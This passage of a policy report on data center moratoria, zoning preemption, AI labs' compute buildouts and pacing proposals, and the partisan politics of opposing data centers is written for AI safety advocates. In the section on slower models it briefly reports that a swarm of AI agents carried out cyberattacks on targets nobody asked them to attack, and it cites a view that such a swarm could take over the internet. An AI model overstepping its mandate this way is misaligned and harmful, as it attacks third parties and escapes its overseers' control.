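| Zoning board, town council or county board | Use of land | Refuse a rezoning or adopt a moratorium |
| State environmental agency | Air pollution and runoff from building sites | Withhold permits, including those for gas turbines |
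| State utility commission | Electricity rates and utilities' contracts with big customers | Reject a contract or make the terms expensive |
| Grid operator | Connections to the high-voltage grid | Delay or refuse a connection |
| Federal permit agencies | Wetlands, protected species and federal land | Refuse a permit, if the project needs one |
| Congress | National law | Halt construction everywhere |

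A project on private land may need almost no federal permits, which limits how much the federal government can help by speeding them up.

Local governments get their zoning powers from their states, so a state can limit those powers or take them away. Michigan, for example, bans exclusionary zoning, and the developer in Saline Township used that ban to reverse a refusal. Congress can't order a county to issue a permit, but it can pass a law that lets developers build without one.

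A governor's power depends partly on who runs the grid. Texas has its own, operated by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), and federal regulators have little authority over it. Governor Greg Abbott could therefore freeze new connections by sending a letter. Pennsylvania belongs to PJM, a federally regulated grid operator that covers 13 states and Washington, D.C., so its governor has to rely on powers such as state permits. *Shapiro signs executive order restricting data center development* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that Governor Josh Shapiro did that in August, after his data center plan stalled in the legislature. Pennsylvania now requires local consent before issuing state permits, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026). A township's refusal therefore blocks the state permits too, which is the opposite of preemption.

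### What Washington has done so far

*Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, an executive order President Trump signed in July 2025, directs federal agencies to speed up their reviews of AI data centers that add more than 100 megawatts of demand. It also covers the power plants and transmission lines that serve them. The order gives no agency power over local zoning.

The order's offer of federal land matters more to a town that wants to refuse a data center. The order directs the Interior, Energy and Defense departments to find sites for data centers, and the Energy Department soon picked four of its own, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee. A local zoning board generally has little say over federal land. The developer would still need electricity and usually a state air permit, but a campaign that had planned to win at the county board would have to oppose the project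 in another forum.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates the transmission of electricity between states. In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked it to take charge of how users above 20 megawatts connect to that system, which states and utilities have mostly handled. *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (Depp, 2026) reports that FERC has also told the grid operator PJM to write clearer rules for data centers next to power plants. Even if adopted in full, Wright's proposal would leave zoning alone, but it could make it harder for states outside Texas to stop data centers by refusing to connect them.

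In 2026, the White House mostly added a promise to keep households from paying for data centers' power. In July, Trump expanded this promise, the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, to more than 200 signatories, including 23 governors and 27 developers. Independent Women's *Our Sputnik Moment* (2026), which supports the pledge, describes it as voluntary.

| Federal action | Does it override local zoning? |
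|---|---|
| July 2025 executive order | No, it speeds up federal reviews |
| Offer of federal land | In practice it often would, but only on that land |
| FERC rules on large connections | No, but they could weaken state control over the grid |
| Ratepayer Protection Pledge | No, it is voluntary |

Congress has considered going further. Representative Michael Baumgartner's Protect American AI Act would let data centers skip environmental reviews and would sharply limit lawsuits against them, according to Earthjustice's *How We Rallied a Big Coalition*. Senator Tom Cotton has proposed less federal regulation for data centers that supply their own power. But the House voted overwhelmingly to make state regulators consider charging data centers for the full cost of their electricity, according to News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026). The vote suggests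 that members worry more about angry electricity customers than about slow permits.

Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026) cites the Telecommunications Act of 1996 as a precedent for real preemption. Under that law, towns can still hold hearings on cell towers, but they can't reject a tower because residents fear its radio emissions if it meets federal limits. A similar law for data centers could let a town regulate noise but forbid it to consider what the AI models inside might do. Safety advocates should watch for such a clause, since it would exclude their objections while still letting towns consider most of the neighbors' complaints.

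Some of Trump's supporters think he already has the legal tools to override state moratoria, as Overcash (2026) argues in *How Trump can fight data center bans*. New York would have been the obvious place to use them. The day after New York's order, Trump demanded that the state reverse it immediately, and Governor Kathy Hochul refused within hours, according to Stan (2026) in *Trump calls New York’s data centre pause a ‘terrible decision’*. At the end of August, Trump was still making his case on social media, where he wrote "Let Data Reign." An executive order can direct federal agencies, but it can't cancel a state's permit rules unless an existing law gives the president that power.

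### States can override towns in either direction

People who want more housing have had some success getting state legislatures to overrule towns that refuse it. Reason doubts this will work for data centers because governors are joining the crackdown instead of resisting it. *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) counts almost 400 new data center bills in statehouses and Congress in a year. The share of bills offering developers new or larger incentives has also fallen, to about 11% for the 2026 sessions from 32% in Bernard's previous count.

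Several states have considered overriding towns that want data centers. A Georgia bill would bar local governments from permitting them until December 2028, according to the Rockefeller Institute (2026). A South Carolina bill would bar local approvals until the legislature adopts an oversight plan.

Umatilla, a small Oregon city with more than 20 data center projects running or in development, declared a state of emergency in October over Governor Tina Kotek's statewide pause on permits. City officials said the pause put millions of dollars in tax revenue at risk. The emergency resolution authorizes the city manager to pursue legal remedies. According to Heatmap News' *A First-Of-Its-Kind State of Emergency* (2026), Umatilla appears to be the first local government to threaten to sue over such a pause. A safety group that defends local control in Michigan should expect someone to ask whether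 it supports local control in Umatilla too.

Threatening towns with preemption can also backfire. Politico reported that former senator Kyrsten Sinema, who co-founded a lobbying group backed by Microsoft and Meta, has warned Arizona officials about federal authority over their decisions. She told planning commissioners in Chandler that federal preemption was coming, but the city council unanimously rejected the data center project.

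The industry has since tried a friendlier approach. In September 2026, OpenAI, SoftBank, the investment firm Blackstone and its data center company QTS launched the American Infrastructure Alliance with several construction unions. According to *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* (Nichols, 2026), the group plans to start in Texas, Georgia, Ohio, Iowa, Pennsylvania, Indiana and South Carolina. It wants to help states and towns write standards for data centers in 2027, and hopes that in return they won't adopt moratoria. *OpenAI, Blackstone, Softbank form US data center lobbying group* (Cawley, 2026) describes the alliance's first job more bluntly as stopping states from blocking data centers.

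The unions make the alliance a serious opponent. Sanders's bill demands union jobs as a condition for lifting its halt, and the alliance can offer those jobs without restricting any AI models. A poll the alliance paid for in Ohio found that 67% of people viewed data centers unfavorably and 18% favorably, but that opinion reversed when the data centers came with promises of low electricity costs, jobs and tax revenue. Because it funded the poll, the alliance may have tested the promises that worked best. *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports a separate poll in which promises to cover power costs and reduce local environmental damage also weakened support for statewide moratoria.

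Like the alliance, Build American AI has money to spend. The group, which is tied to a pro-AI super PAC, had about $50 million on hand when it announced a campaign for data centers in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026).

### What lasted in Maine, California and Texas

Maine's legislature was the first in the country to pass a statewide moratorium on data centers. It would have stopped those above 20 megawatts until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it on April 24, 2026. Mills said she supported a temporary halt and would have signed the bill if it had exempted a project at a former paper mill in the town of Jay. A safety group in the supporters' position should have accepted that exemption to save the rest of the moratorium, unless the Jay site was going to train frontier models.

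The ban in Monterey Park, a California city of about 60,000 people, looks much more durable. In 2026, 88% of voters there approved a permanent ban on data centers. Under California law, a city council generally can't repeal an ordinance that voters adopted without holding another vote. The state legislature could still override the ban, but overruling so many voters on behalf of an unpopular industry would be politically risky. The ban covers only one city, though, so a developer can build in another.

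Governor Abbott's August 3 freeze on new grid connections in Texas covered far more land. According to Cobler's *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers* (2026), regulators had to audit up to 300 projects before lifting the freeze, though ERCOT had already planned to audit several proposals. ERCOT expected the work to take several months, according to Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026).

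On September 21, Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop approving data center permits. Watchdog groups soon noticed that the agency was still clearing some construction permits, so it suspended those and shut down its automated filing system. Abbott lost his reelection on November 3. Ten days later, his office told the agency that ERCOT had finished gathering information about effects on communities, and the agency resumed normal permit reviews, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026). The environmental pause had lasted less than eight weeks. It ended before the public could read the full findings that were supposed to justify ending it, which ERCOT was due to present on December 10.

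Many local moratoria will soon be up for renewal. Local governments adopted 173 in June 2026, compared with 8 in June 2025, according to *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (Davis and Olson, 2026). If most of them run for 12 months, the most common initial term, they will lapse around June 2027 unless officials vote to extend them. Campaigners will then have to bring supporters back to the same local meetings, possibly without a specific project to oppose.

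Developers can get around some halts by generating their own power. Prime Data Centers has proposed a 450-megawatt data center beside a gas plant in Hanover Township, Pennsylvania, and says the site can run without power from the utility's connection. Depp explains that a company short of compute may lose more by waiting years for a grid connection than it would spend on its own, more expensive power. But many such sites still need the grid for backup or balancing.

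A freeze on grid connections is therefore weak on its own. A developer who generates power on site still needs zoning approval and, to burn gas, usually an air permit, although xAI ran turbines in Memphis for months without one. Abbott's September order was important because, while it lasted, a Texas developer who gave up on the grid still had trouble getting permits for gas turbines.

### What the midterms changed

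The biggest change was in Texas, which has a quarter of the country's planned AI construction (Bickerton, 2026, *Texas hits brakes on data centers*). Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who promised an "immediate moratorium" on data centers until the legislature passes new protections. If Texas blocked a quarter of a year's American construction and none of it moved, American developers would fall about two months behind, according to the delay formula. Two months is an upper bound, because projects with permits could continue and others would go elsewhere, but it is much longer than the delay from New York's order.

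Hinojosa may find the promise hard to keep. Abbott's appointees will still hold most of the seats on the utility and environmental commissions when she takes office in January, and a Texas governor can't easily remove a predecessor's appointees. They may not follow her letters as they did Abbott's.

Hinojosa's timetable does give campaigners a chance to bargain, though. The Texas legislature's next regular session runs from January to the end of May 2027, and the following one doesn't begin until 2029. If she can hold the moratorium in place, companies will badly want a law passed by May. Her conditions include union labor and an end to non-disclosure agreements. A safety group that wants to add a condition about AI models has a few months to do so.

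In Maine, the vetoed bill could return under an incoming governor who has called for a statewide halt. Georgia also elected a governor who wants one. Voters favored tighter control in nearly all of the year's local ballot measures, so legislators in other states have less reason to fear supporting it than they did a year ago.

The elections made a new federal law less likely, whether to override local refusals or to impose a national halt. Democrats won both houses of Congress, so a bill to override refusals would need their support. A halt would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto. Until January 2029, the main federal threat to local refusals will probably come from agencies offering land, changing grid rules and joining lawsuits. The Justice Department joined one in Mississippi on xAI's side.

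### Trading early or waiting for a backlash

Some advocates would conclude that local leverage is temporary and that they should trade it while they can. Moratoria expire, and the polls suggest that companies can reduce opposition by promising to pay for their own electricity. The alliance has also said it wants a deal in 2027. One of its members, OpenAI, trains frontier models and could make promises about them. A company like QTS only rents out buildings, so it couldn't agree to limits on its tenants' training runs.

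A group that trades away a data center halt needs to get something that will outlast the halt. A state law on AI models may be easier for the federal government to attack than the data center rule the group gave up. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that called for a federal law to preempt many of them. The order excluded state laws on data center infrastructure from that proposal, apart from general permitting reforms. An enforceable contract with the company, covering inspections or published safety tests, might therefore be more secure than a state law.

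Others would rather let the industry overreach. Baumgartner's bill united a large coalition against it, and lawsuits like the one in Saline Township have brought in unlikely allies. In June 2026 Representative Rob Bresnahan, a Pennsylvania Republican, introduced a bill to protect towns from developers who sue to overturn a refusal, according to Ripon Advance's *Bresnahan’s Local Control Protection Act addresses data center development* (2026). He said he wanted to shield towns from "the legal wrath of billion-dollar corporations." The question of who gets to decide is also much closer to the safety argument than a dispute over water is.

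But anger about an override doesn't reverse it. Saline's opponents sent regulators thousands of comments after the settlement, and the developer still broke ground. A movement for local control would also have little reason to support a national pause on AI and would have to defend Umatilla's right to build. Anyone waiting for this movement should be able to name the AI law it would help pass.

Trading early looks better than waiting for any halt with an end date, as long as the residents who won it agree and the company offers something that restricts AI models. If the company offers only cheaper electricity, the residents may still want the deal, but a safety group has no reason to use its influence to get it signed. Supporters of a permanent ban like Monterey Park's, however, lose nothing by waiting for a better offer. A group can bargain over a halt in Texas while opposing a preemption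 bill in Congress. It has until the end of May to bargain in Texas, and if the legislature passes a law about electricity and water before then, the halt will probably end with no conditions on AI.

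## Weighing the case safety-focused developers make for building faster

Anthropic has warned for years that people could lose control of AI. It has also asked the federal government to help developers build data centers without going through local zoning boards. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, admits a tension between the two but thinks a careful company can do both.

### What Anthropic wants from Washington

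Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) estimates that the American AI industry will need at least 50 gigawatts of electric capacity by 2028, more than three times Bernstein's figure for all data centers now running in the country. Frontier training would take 20 to 25 gigawatts of that, enough for four or five companies to each have a 5-gigawatt data center.

The 50-gigawatt figure comes mostly from outside forecasts of AI companies' demand for power. One put worldwide demand at 117 gigawatts in 2028, and the United States accounts for almost half of the world's data center power use. Anthropic assumed that the country must keep its share, and so treated a forecast of demand as a national requirement. The figure isn't an estimate of how fast AI can safely advance. Parts of it may also be too high. Anthropic expected one training run to use a 5-gigawatt data center in 2028, but Fairwater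 Wisconsin, among the largest campuses planned for that year, would draw only about 3 gigawatts, including cooling.

To get there, Anthropic suggested that the government:

- lease Defense and Energy Department land to developers, which would avoid state and local zoning;
- speed up federal environmental reviews, partly by studying the general effects of data centers before anyone picks a site;
- let the Energy Department approve some power lines in place of state regulators;
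- order utilities to connect projects that are critical to national security, as a last resort.

None of the steps in the paper's summary would make faster permits conditional on how a developer tests its models. Anthropic also suggested exploring whether a Clean Air Act exemption could cover data centers on leased federal land, and ten months later it agreed to rent Colossus.

### Anthropic's own buildout

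In November 2025 Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for data centers in New York and Texas, the two states whose governors ordered halts the following summer. In *Anthropic's Mega Data Center Sprint ahead of its Mega-AI IPO*, Parekh (2026) reports that the company has since signed about $530 billion of leases and puts its capacity at 1.4 gigawatts in 2025, 5 in 2026 and more than 15 in 2028. The 2028 figure would be nearly a third of the national target.

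Anthropic promised in February 2026 to pay for all the grid upgrades its data centers need. It also said it would bring new power online to match their use and cover any price increases they caused until then. Plautz (2026), in *Anthropic pledges to cover data center electricity costs*, reports that the White House was discussing a similar pledge with large tech companies. Where Anthropic rents space in existing data centers, it said only that it was "exploring further ways" to address its effect on prices. In the same announcement, it repeated the 50-gigawatt figure and called for faster permits.

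Worland (2026) reports in *The Climate Question Hanging Over Anthropic's IPO* that much of the new power will come from gas. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) estimates that Anthropic could emit 32 million metric tons of carbon dioxide in 2028, about as much as seven million American cars.

The other leading developers also want more electric power. OpenAI (2026) lists infrastructure and energy among its policy priorities, alongside frontier model safety, and it helped found the American Infrastructure Alliance. *The Rise of AI* quotes Google, which owns DeepMind, calling for an "expedited effort" to expand the country's energy systems.

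### Why a worried company would want more compute

In a November essay (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*), Amodei says he thinks the danger from AI depends heavily on how developers build it, so a careful developer can reduce the risk from other developers' models as well as its own. For example, when a few job candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice it has adopted, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and says it works best for the company in the lead.

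Combined with the energy paper, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Someone will build very powerful AI whatever one company does.
2. A careful developer at the frontier can study the most capable models and influence both its competitors and the rules.
3. Staying at the frontier takes an enormous amount of compute.
4. Authoritarian governments must not get there first, so democracies should host that compute.
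5. American permits are too slow, so the federal government should speed them up.

The second and third steps are reasons for Anthropic to have about as much compute as its competitors, not for the country to have 50 gigawatts. If every American developer had half as much compute, Anthropic would be in the same position relative to OpenAI and Google. Faster permits would also help companies that Anthropic considers less careful. The case for a faster national buildout therefore depends mostly on the fourth step, which is the race objection again.

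Someone could accept that it's good to have Anthropic at the frontier and still support a halt that slows every developer equally. But they should be wary of a campaign that blocks only Anthropic's data centers, since that could put a company they trust less in the lead. Anyone who shares MIRI's view of superintelligence has little reason to accept the argument for keeping Anthropic at the frontier.

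It is also unclear how close to the frontier a careful company needs to be. Amodei concedes in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. Around 2022, some people in AI safety had the impression that Anthropic, which is now one of the leaders, would avoid pushing the frontier forward with its releases, although it never made a firm public commitment to do so.

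Safety researchers also don't need the next model to have something to study. In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how AI goes right and wrong. Researchers do need compute for their experiments, but that is a reason to give them more of Anthropic's compute, and it doesn't require a 5-gigawatt training run.

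### Profit, speed and the missing brake

Anthropic stands to make a lot of money from the policy it recommends. Karpf points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that the company is winning the race Amodei warns about and has been preparing to sell shares to the public. By Parekh's figures, switching on its data centers sooner is worth $1.3 billion a month. A company in that position would want faster permits whether or not it believed the safety argument, so an advocate can infer very little about its motives from the request.

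That doesn't make the argument wrong. Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. In the fall of 2026, it also began giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, without waiting for competitors to do the same. This is a real concession, although it doesn't reduce how much the company builds. In *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, Albergotti (2026) suspects that slowing down suits the labs commercially, since an endless race to build bigger models may be a poor sales pitch. If he is right, Anthropic has a selfish reason to keep its word about slowing down.

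A second problem is that building more speeds up the race. Amodei admits this, writing that "being ahead also accelerates the field." He responds that others would build powerful AI anyway. That argument has some merit, but every developer can make it, and it gets less convincing as a company moves from keeping up with the leaders to taking the lead.

The objection most relevant to data center campaigns is that faster permits would take away a means of slowing construction that the public might want. Anthropic describes its federal land proposal as "swapping out" local zoning for a federal review that Washington can accelerate. Saline Township lost its fight against a data center, but its zoning power led to a lawsuit, and the settlement gave the township $14 million and a noise limit. It would have had much less bargaining power on federal land.

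Anthropic wants developers to choose sites that do little harm to nearby communities and to pay for the power lines themselves. That would satisfy many neighbors, but not people who want to refuse the AI itself. A national law on the pace of AI would be a much better way to slow it than local zoning decisions. But no such law exists, so Anthropic is asking the public to give up the means it has now before it gets the better one, and an advocate could reasonably ask for the law first.

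### Slower models and faster construction

Amodei's position has changed since the energy paper. In September 2026 he wrote that companies must slow the pace at which they improve AI, and he gave two reasons. The first was that AI has advanced much faster since the summer because it increasingly helps build its own successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He thinks a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months.

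He still rejects a pause. He wants independent evaluators working inside every frontier company, limits that companies in democracies agree on, and an attempt to coordinate with China. In November he also outlined a law that would include speed limits to stop AI from improving itself without restraint. He thinks an extra year or two spent on safety research could greatly reduce the risk. In his view, the 2023 call for a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the danger from them.

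OpenAI followed on November 30 with *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, while calling it "imperative to continue building smarter AI." Companies would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, considers this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. OpenAI's other plans give some support to that view. *Building standards for the next phase of AI* puts building an automated AI researcher under the first of the company's three main goals, and Amodei wants to slow down AI that does AI research.

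The companies don't yet agree on what to measure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes perplexity, or how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own figures in reply, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but warned that perplexity ignores the later training that teaches models to write code and solve problems. A limit on perplexity could therefore push companies to do more of that training. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to estimate how much progress would continue under a limit. Among models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best ones did. A limit might therefore halve the speed of progress at most, if the leading companies' private models behave the same way,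 but Ivanov doubts anyone can assume they do.

Even an imperfect limit of this kind could gain more time than blocking construction. If compute triples every year, campaigners would have to remove two thirds of it to gain the year Amodei wants. A cap that halved the speed of progress would gain a year after two years, without blocking any construction. Limits on capability can also cover improvements that need no new hardware. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a member of the evaluation group METR who prefers perplexity to compute alone for this reason.

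A company can ask for more electricity and slower AI development without contradicting itself, because it could use the extra compute to serve customers and do safety research. But the data centers are already being built, while the limits on development are still mostly proposals.

| Company | What it wants to build | What it would limit | Status of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50 GW nationally by 2028, with over 15 GW for itself | The pace of AI progress, especially AI improving itself | Evaluators at work; no law yet |
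| OpenAI | The Stargate campuses and smarter AI | How far AI may exceed people | A proposal |
| Google | More American energy capacity | Hassabis said he would support a pause if everyone paused | A conditional remark |

The combination also carries the risk Gan described, that more compute makes cheating on a limit faster. Neither OpenAI's two principles nor the five headings of Amodei's proposed law mention the number of data centers. Anthropic chose its target of 50 gigawatts by 2028 more than a year before Amodei called for slower progress, so an advocate could fairly ask him whether he still wants it.

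### Choosing between the labs and the neighbors

A safety group that opposes data centers may lose friends at the labs. Anthropic's staff include people the group might want to recruit or learn from, and the company cares about local opposition. Heatmap News' *Anthropic's IPO Filing Is Worried About Data Center Power, ESG Backlash* (2026) reports that the company told investors that permitting delays and scrutiny from local communities could hurt its business. But people at the labs don't all want the same thing. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, has written in favor of restraining AI development.

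A safety group that campaigned for faster permits would also have trouble persuading critics that it was independent. Schneier and Sanders already regard much of the politics of AI safety as industry marketing, and some funders' ties to the labs make that suspicion more plausible. Anthropic's own reputation is suffering too. Climate Power's *Anthropic Is Now a Worse-Polluting Data Center Company Than Elon Musk* (2026) attacks the company for buying gas power while marketing itself as the responsible lab, and Joshi (2026), in *Why Anthropic's ultra-dirty deal shouldn't surprise you at all*, is annoyed that well-meaning progressives like it at all.

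Safety advocates could avoid adopting either side's whole position by asking the labs to make their own promises binding. Anthropic already gives evaluators access. A group could offer not to oppose a permit if the company wrote that access into an enforceable contract with the state or county and promised not to train new models at the site without it. Anthropic should give up little by agreeing if it means what it says, and a refusal would be evidence about whether it does.

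Anthropic's dependence on partners gives campaigners some leverage. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) counts $213.8 billion of compute commitments that are conditional or that one side can end. Some depend on a partner's financing, facilities or approvals, and nearly all of the spending would come after September 2027. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, thinks money is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to Anthropic's growth, which makes the approvals more important. However, the partner will often be the permit applicant, so Anthropic would have to sign the contract too.

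Anthropic's employees have an earlier opportunity in Memphis, where SpaceX owns the campuses. From January 2027, Anthropic can leave the first of its two agreements with SpaceX on 90 days' notice, and employees could press it to do so unless the turbines get permits and pollution controls.

The next Congress will be a good test of the labs' sincerity. Safety advocates will have much less reason to fight over zoning if the labs lobby as hard for limits on how fast AI is developed as they do for permits, and a law passes. But if the labs get their federal land and the limits never make it out of committee, advocates who gave up on local refusals to stay on good terms with the labs will have made a mistake.

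## Choosing partners without making AI safety a partisan climate cause

A safety group that sides with local opponents of data centers has to choose which of them to work with. They range from democratic socialists to a woman who helped organize Donald Trump's January 6 rally. Because Trump can veto bills until January 2029, a federal law on AI will need some Republican support. If Republicans see AI safety as another environmental cause, many of them will oppose a bill regardless of its contents.

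### How an issue picks a party

Most people have no firm opinion on a new technical issue, so they look to the positions of politicians and groups they already know, which political scientists call cues. The same cue can attract some people and repel others. For example, some Republicans will like an idea because Trump likes it, and some Democrats will dislike it for the same reason.

*What do people know about data centers?* (Plautz and Marshall, 2026) reports a January 2026 Politico poll of 2,093 adults in which 49% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris supported a plan to build more data centers in the United States. Only 28% did when the question described a push by Trump to develop AI by building them. Support among undecided voters fell from 36% to 15%. The second question added AI as well as Trump, so his name may not account for the whole drop. It would be useful to run the same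 test on Republicans with Bernie Sanders's name.

Safety advocates most fear that their cause will become partisan the way climate change did. In 2008 the Republican presidential candidate, John McCain, promised to cap greenhouse gas emissions, and Newt Gingrich, a former Republican speaker of the House, made an ad with the Democratic speaker, Nancy Pelosi, calling for action. Within a few years hardly any prominent Republican would have done either. Researchers usually give two explanations. One is that conservative politicians and groups funded by fossil fuel companies taught Republican voters to doubt the science. The other is that those voters turned against the cause because Democrats, above all Al Gore, had become its public face. Both probably contributed. The second should worry safety advocates more, because it means that having a popular spokesman from one party can be enough to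 drive away the other party's voters.

The fight over fracking, which extracts gas by forcing water into buried rock, is a closer match because it also began with local complaints about water, noise and heavy industry. Alex Beauchamp of Food & Water Watch told Teirstein and Yoder that many Republicans were angry about fracking at first. New York banned it in 2014, and he expected other states to follow. Instead, the industry and Republican officials presented the campaign as a green plot against energy and workers, and only five states now have a ban. Beauchamp thinks the data center fight feels like the early days of the fracking fight. Megan Mullin, who studies public policy at UCLA, warns that once an issue gets broad political attention, "the forces of partisanship tend to overwhelm everything else."

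### Are data centers going the same way?

The table compares polls that asked about a data center near the respondent's home. The Fox News figures come from NOTUS's *Trump's Call to 'Let Data Reign' Clashes with Republicans' Caution*, the Texas figures from The Texas Tribune (2026), and the Politico figures from the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* (2026). Politico compared Harris voters with Trump voters instead of using party membership.

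| Poll | Democrats opposed | Republicans opposed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, March 2026 | 75% | 63% | 12 points |
| University of Texas, June 2026 (Texas only) | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| Fox News, July 2026 | 76% | 60% | 16 points |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, July 2026 | 69% | 54% | 15 points |
| Politico, January 2026 | 33% | 26% | 7 points |
| Politico, July 2026 | 53% | 33% | 20 points |

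The polls worded their questions differently, so the two from Politico are the best evidence of a trend. They show the partisan gap nearly tripling in six months. *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds* (Long and Blaeser, 2026) calls attitudes "increasingly sour and politically polarized." But in September, PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) described the issue as one that unites the parties.

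Republicans grew more doubtful about climate change as Democrats grew more worried, but support for data centers has fallen in both parties, though faster among Democrats. Among Trump voters, it fell from 45% to 34% over six months, according to BTW Media.

Conservative Republicans are more likely than moderate ones to oppose data centers. Teirstein and Yoder cite survey data in which 53% of conservative Republicans opposed a local data center, compared with 44% of moderates. Anthony Leiserowitz, who runs Yale's program on climate communication, wasn't sure he had ever seen a chart where conservative Republicans were closer to liberal Democrats than moderate Republicans were. A safety group looking for Republican partners would normally start with moderates, which may be a mistake on this issue. Overall, though, Gallup found that fewer Republicans than Democrats were strongly opposed (39%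 compared with 56%).

Trump and the White House have given Republicans a clear cue to support data centers. At the end of August, Trump said that communities opposing data centers would end up "backwards and poor." Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) reports that after New York's order, a White House official accused Democrats of wanting to "stifle innovation" and weaken America against China.

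So far many of them haven't listened. *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (Political Wire, 2026) cites an October CNBC poll in which 40% of MAGA supporters opposed a data center within ten miles of home and 29% supported one. Voters have also been giving cues to Republican politicians. Republican candidates in Michigan and Pennsylvania called for pauses. *Are Republicans Souring on Data Centers?* (Caldwell, 2026) reports that the Republican president of Utah's state senate lost his June primary to a challenger who attacked him for backing a 40,000-acre data center project.

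Americans are starting to associate each party with a side on data centers anyway. Politico's *Poll* (2026) reports that by October nearly half of Americans thought Republicans were keener than Democrats to build data centers, up from 38% in January, while 44% expected Democrats to be the party that blocks local projects. Democrats ran almost 80% of the 579 campaign ads that mentioned data centers in close races. They also had more to gain, since 47% of people said they would be more likely to support a Democrat who opposed a local data center, compared with only 36% for a Republican who did.

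The parties may also end up favoring different remedies. *Republicans scramble to remake their stance on data centers* (Weigel, 2026) describes a growing number of Republican candidates who wanted "guardrails" and fewer tax breaks instead of a moratorium. If that becomes the party's position, a safety group that insists on the word "moratorium" will be taking a partisan position, even in a county where everyone opposes the data center.

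### AI regulation was never neutral ground

People who want to keep AI safety out of campaigns against data centers often assume that AI safety is the less partisan issue, and they are right when it comes to general worry about AI. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* cites a 2025 Pew poll in which 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life.

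In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's July survey, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. That 22-point gap is wider than the 15-point gap on local data centers in the same survey. The AI Policy Institute found only a 5-point gap, but it asked about "guardrails," which few people oppose. Either way, majorities of both parties want more regulation, so AI safety advocates could lose a lot of bipartisan support by joining campaigns against data centers, though the parties already differ on regulation.

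Conservatives are much less likely to support a pause on AI than a campaign against a local data center. In CNBC's poll, nearly 55% of MAGA supporters wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on rules, and 27% preferred a pause. Many of the conservatives at a data center hearing would therefore disagree with a safety group about pausing AI, the issue the group cares about most.

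### The case against standing with Sanders

Some people who share Sanders's fear of superintelligence wished he had not announced his moratorium on data centers in March 2026. They agreed that he had named the right dangers, including loss of human control. But most people who dislike data centers are thinking about water and electricity, so they would see a ban as an environmental measure whatever Sanders said about it. He could have proposed a tax on compute instead, which would fit the argument about AI better but be much harder to campaign for.

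The critics mainly feared that opponents of AI regulation would cite the moratorium as proof that safety is left-wing environmentalism in disguise. Supporters of every later proposal to monitor compute or test models would then have to overcome that association first. As a precedent, the critics had in mind some tech investors who turned to Trump in 2024 partly out of anger at progressives, including David Sacks, who went on to shape Trump's AI policy. On this view, the best outcome would be for Sanders's bill to make a pause respectable to discuss and then fail, while safety advocates should explain bioweapons and loss of control to legislators in both parties and work toward a treaty.

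Gallup found that 78% of people who worry about the environment oppose a local data center, compared with 52% of those who don't. Among people who worry about energy supply and prices, 73% are opposed, compared with 65% of those who don't. A campaign that leads with the environment will probably divide people more than one that leads with electricity bills or with the complaint that residents weren't consulted.

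But the argument is stronger against a national bill with Sanders's name on it than against data center campaigns in general. A safety advocate who testifies in a rural county that voted heavily for Trump isn't joining the left. Sanders will also keep linking data centers to extinction whether or not safety groups help him. If they kept quiet, he would remain the best-known person making that connection, which is roughly what happened with Gore and climate change.

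Some advocates draw a different lesson from climate change and want to stop recruiting on the left and concentrate on Republicans. That makes some sense for a group whose members are nearly all Democrats. But it seems wasteful as a plan for the whole movement, because Democrats are now taking over Congress and their voters are the most eager for regulation.

### Does anyone in these campaigns want degrowth?

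Degrowth is the view that rich economies should deliberately shrink their use of energy and materials. It is unpopular in both parties, and many people in AI safety dislike it too, because they want cheap energy and new medicines and object only to one dangerous technology. If AI safety advocates became known for supporting degrowth, they would lose allies.

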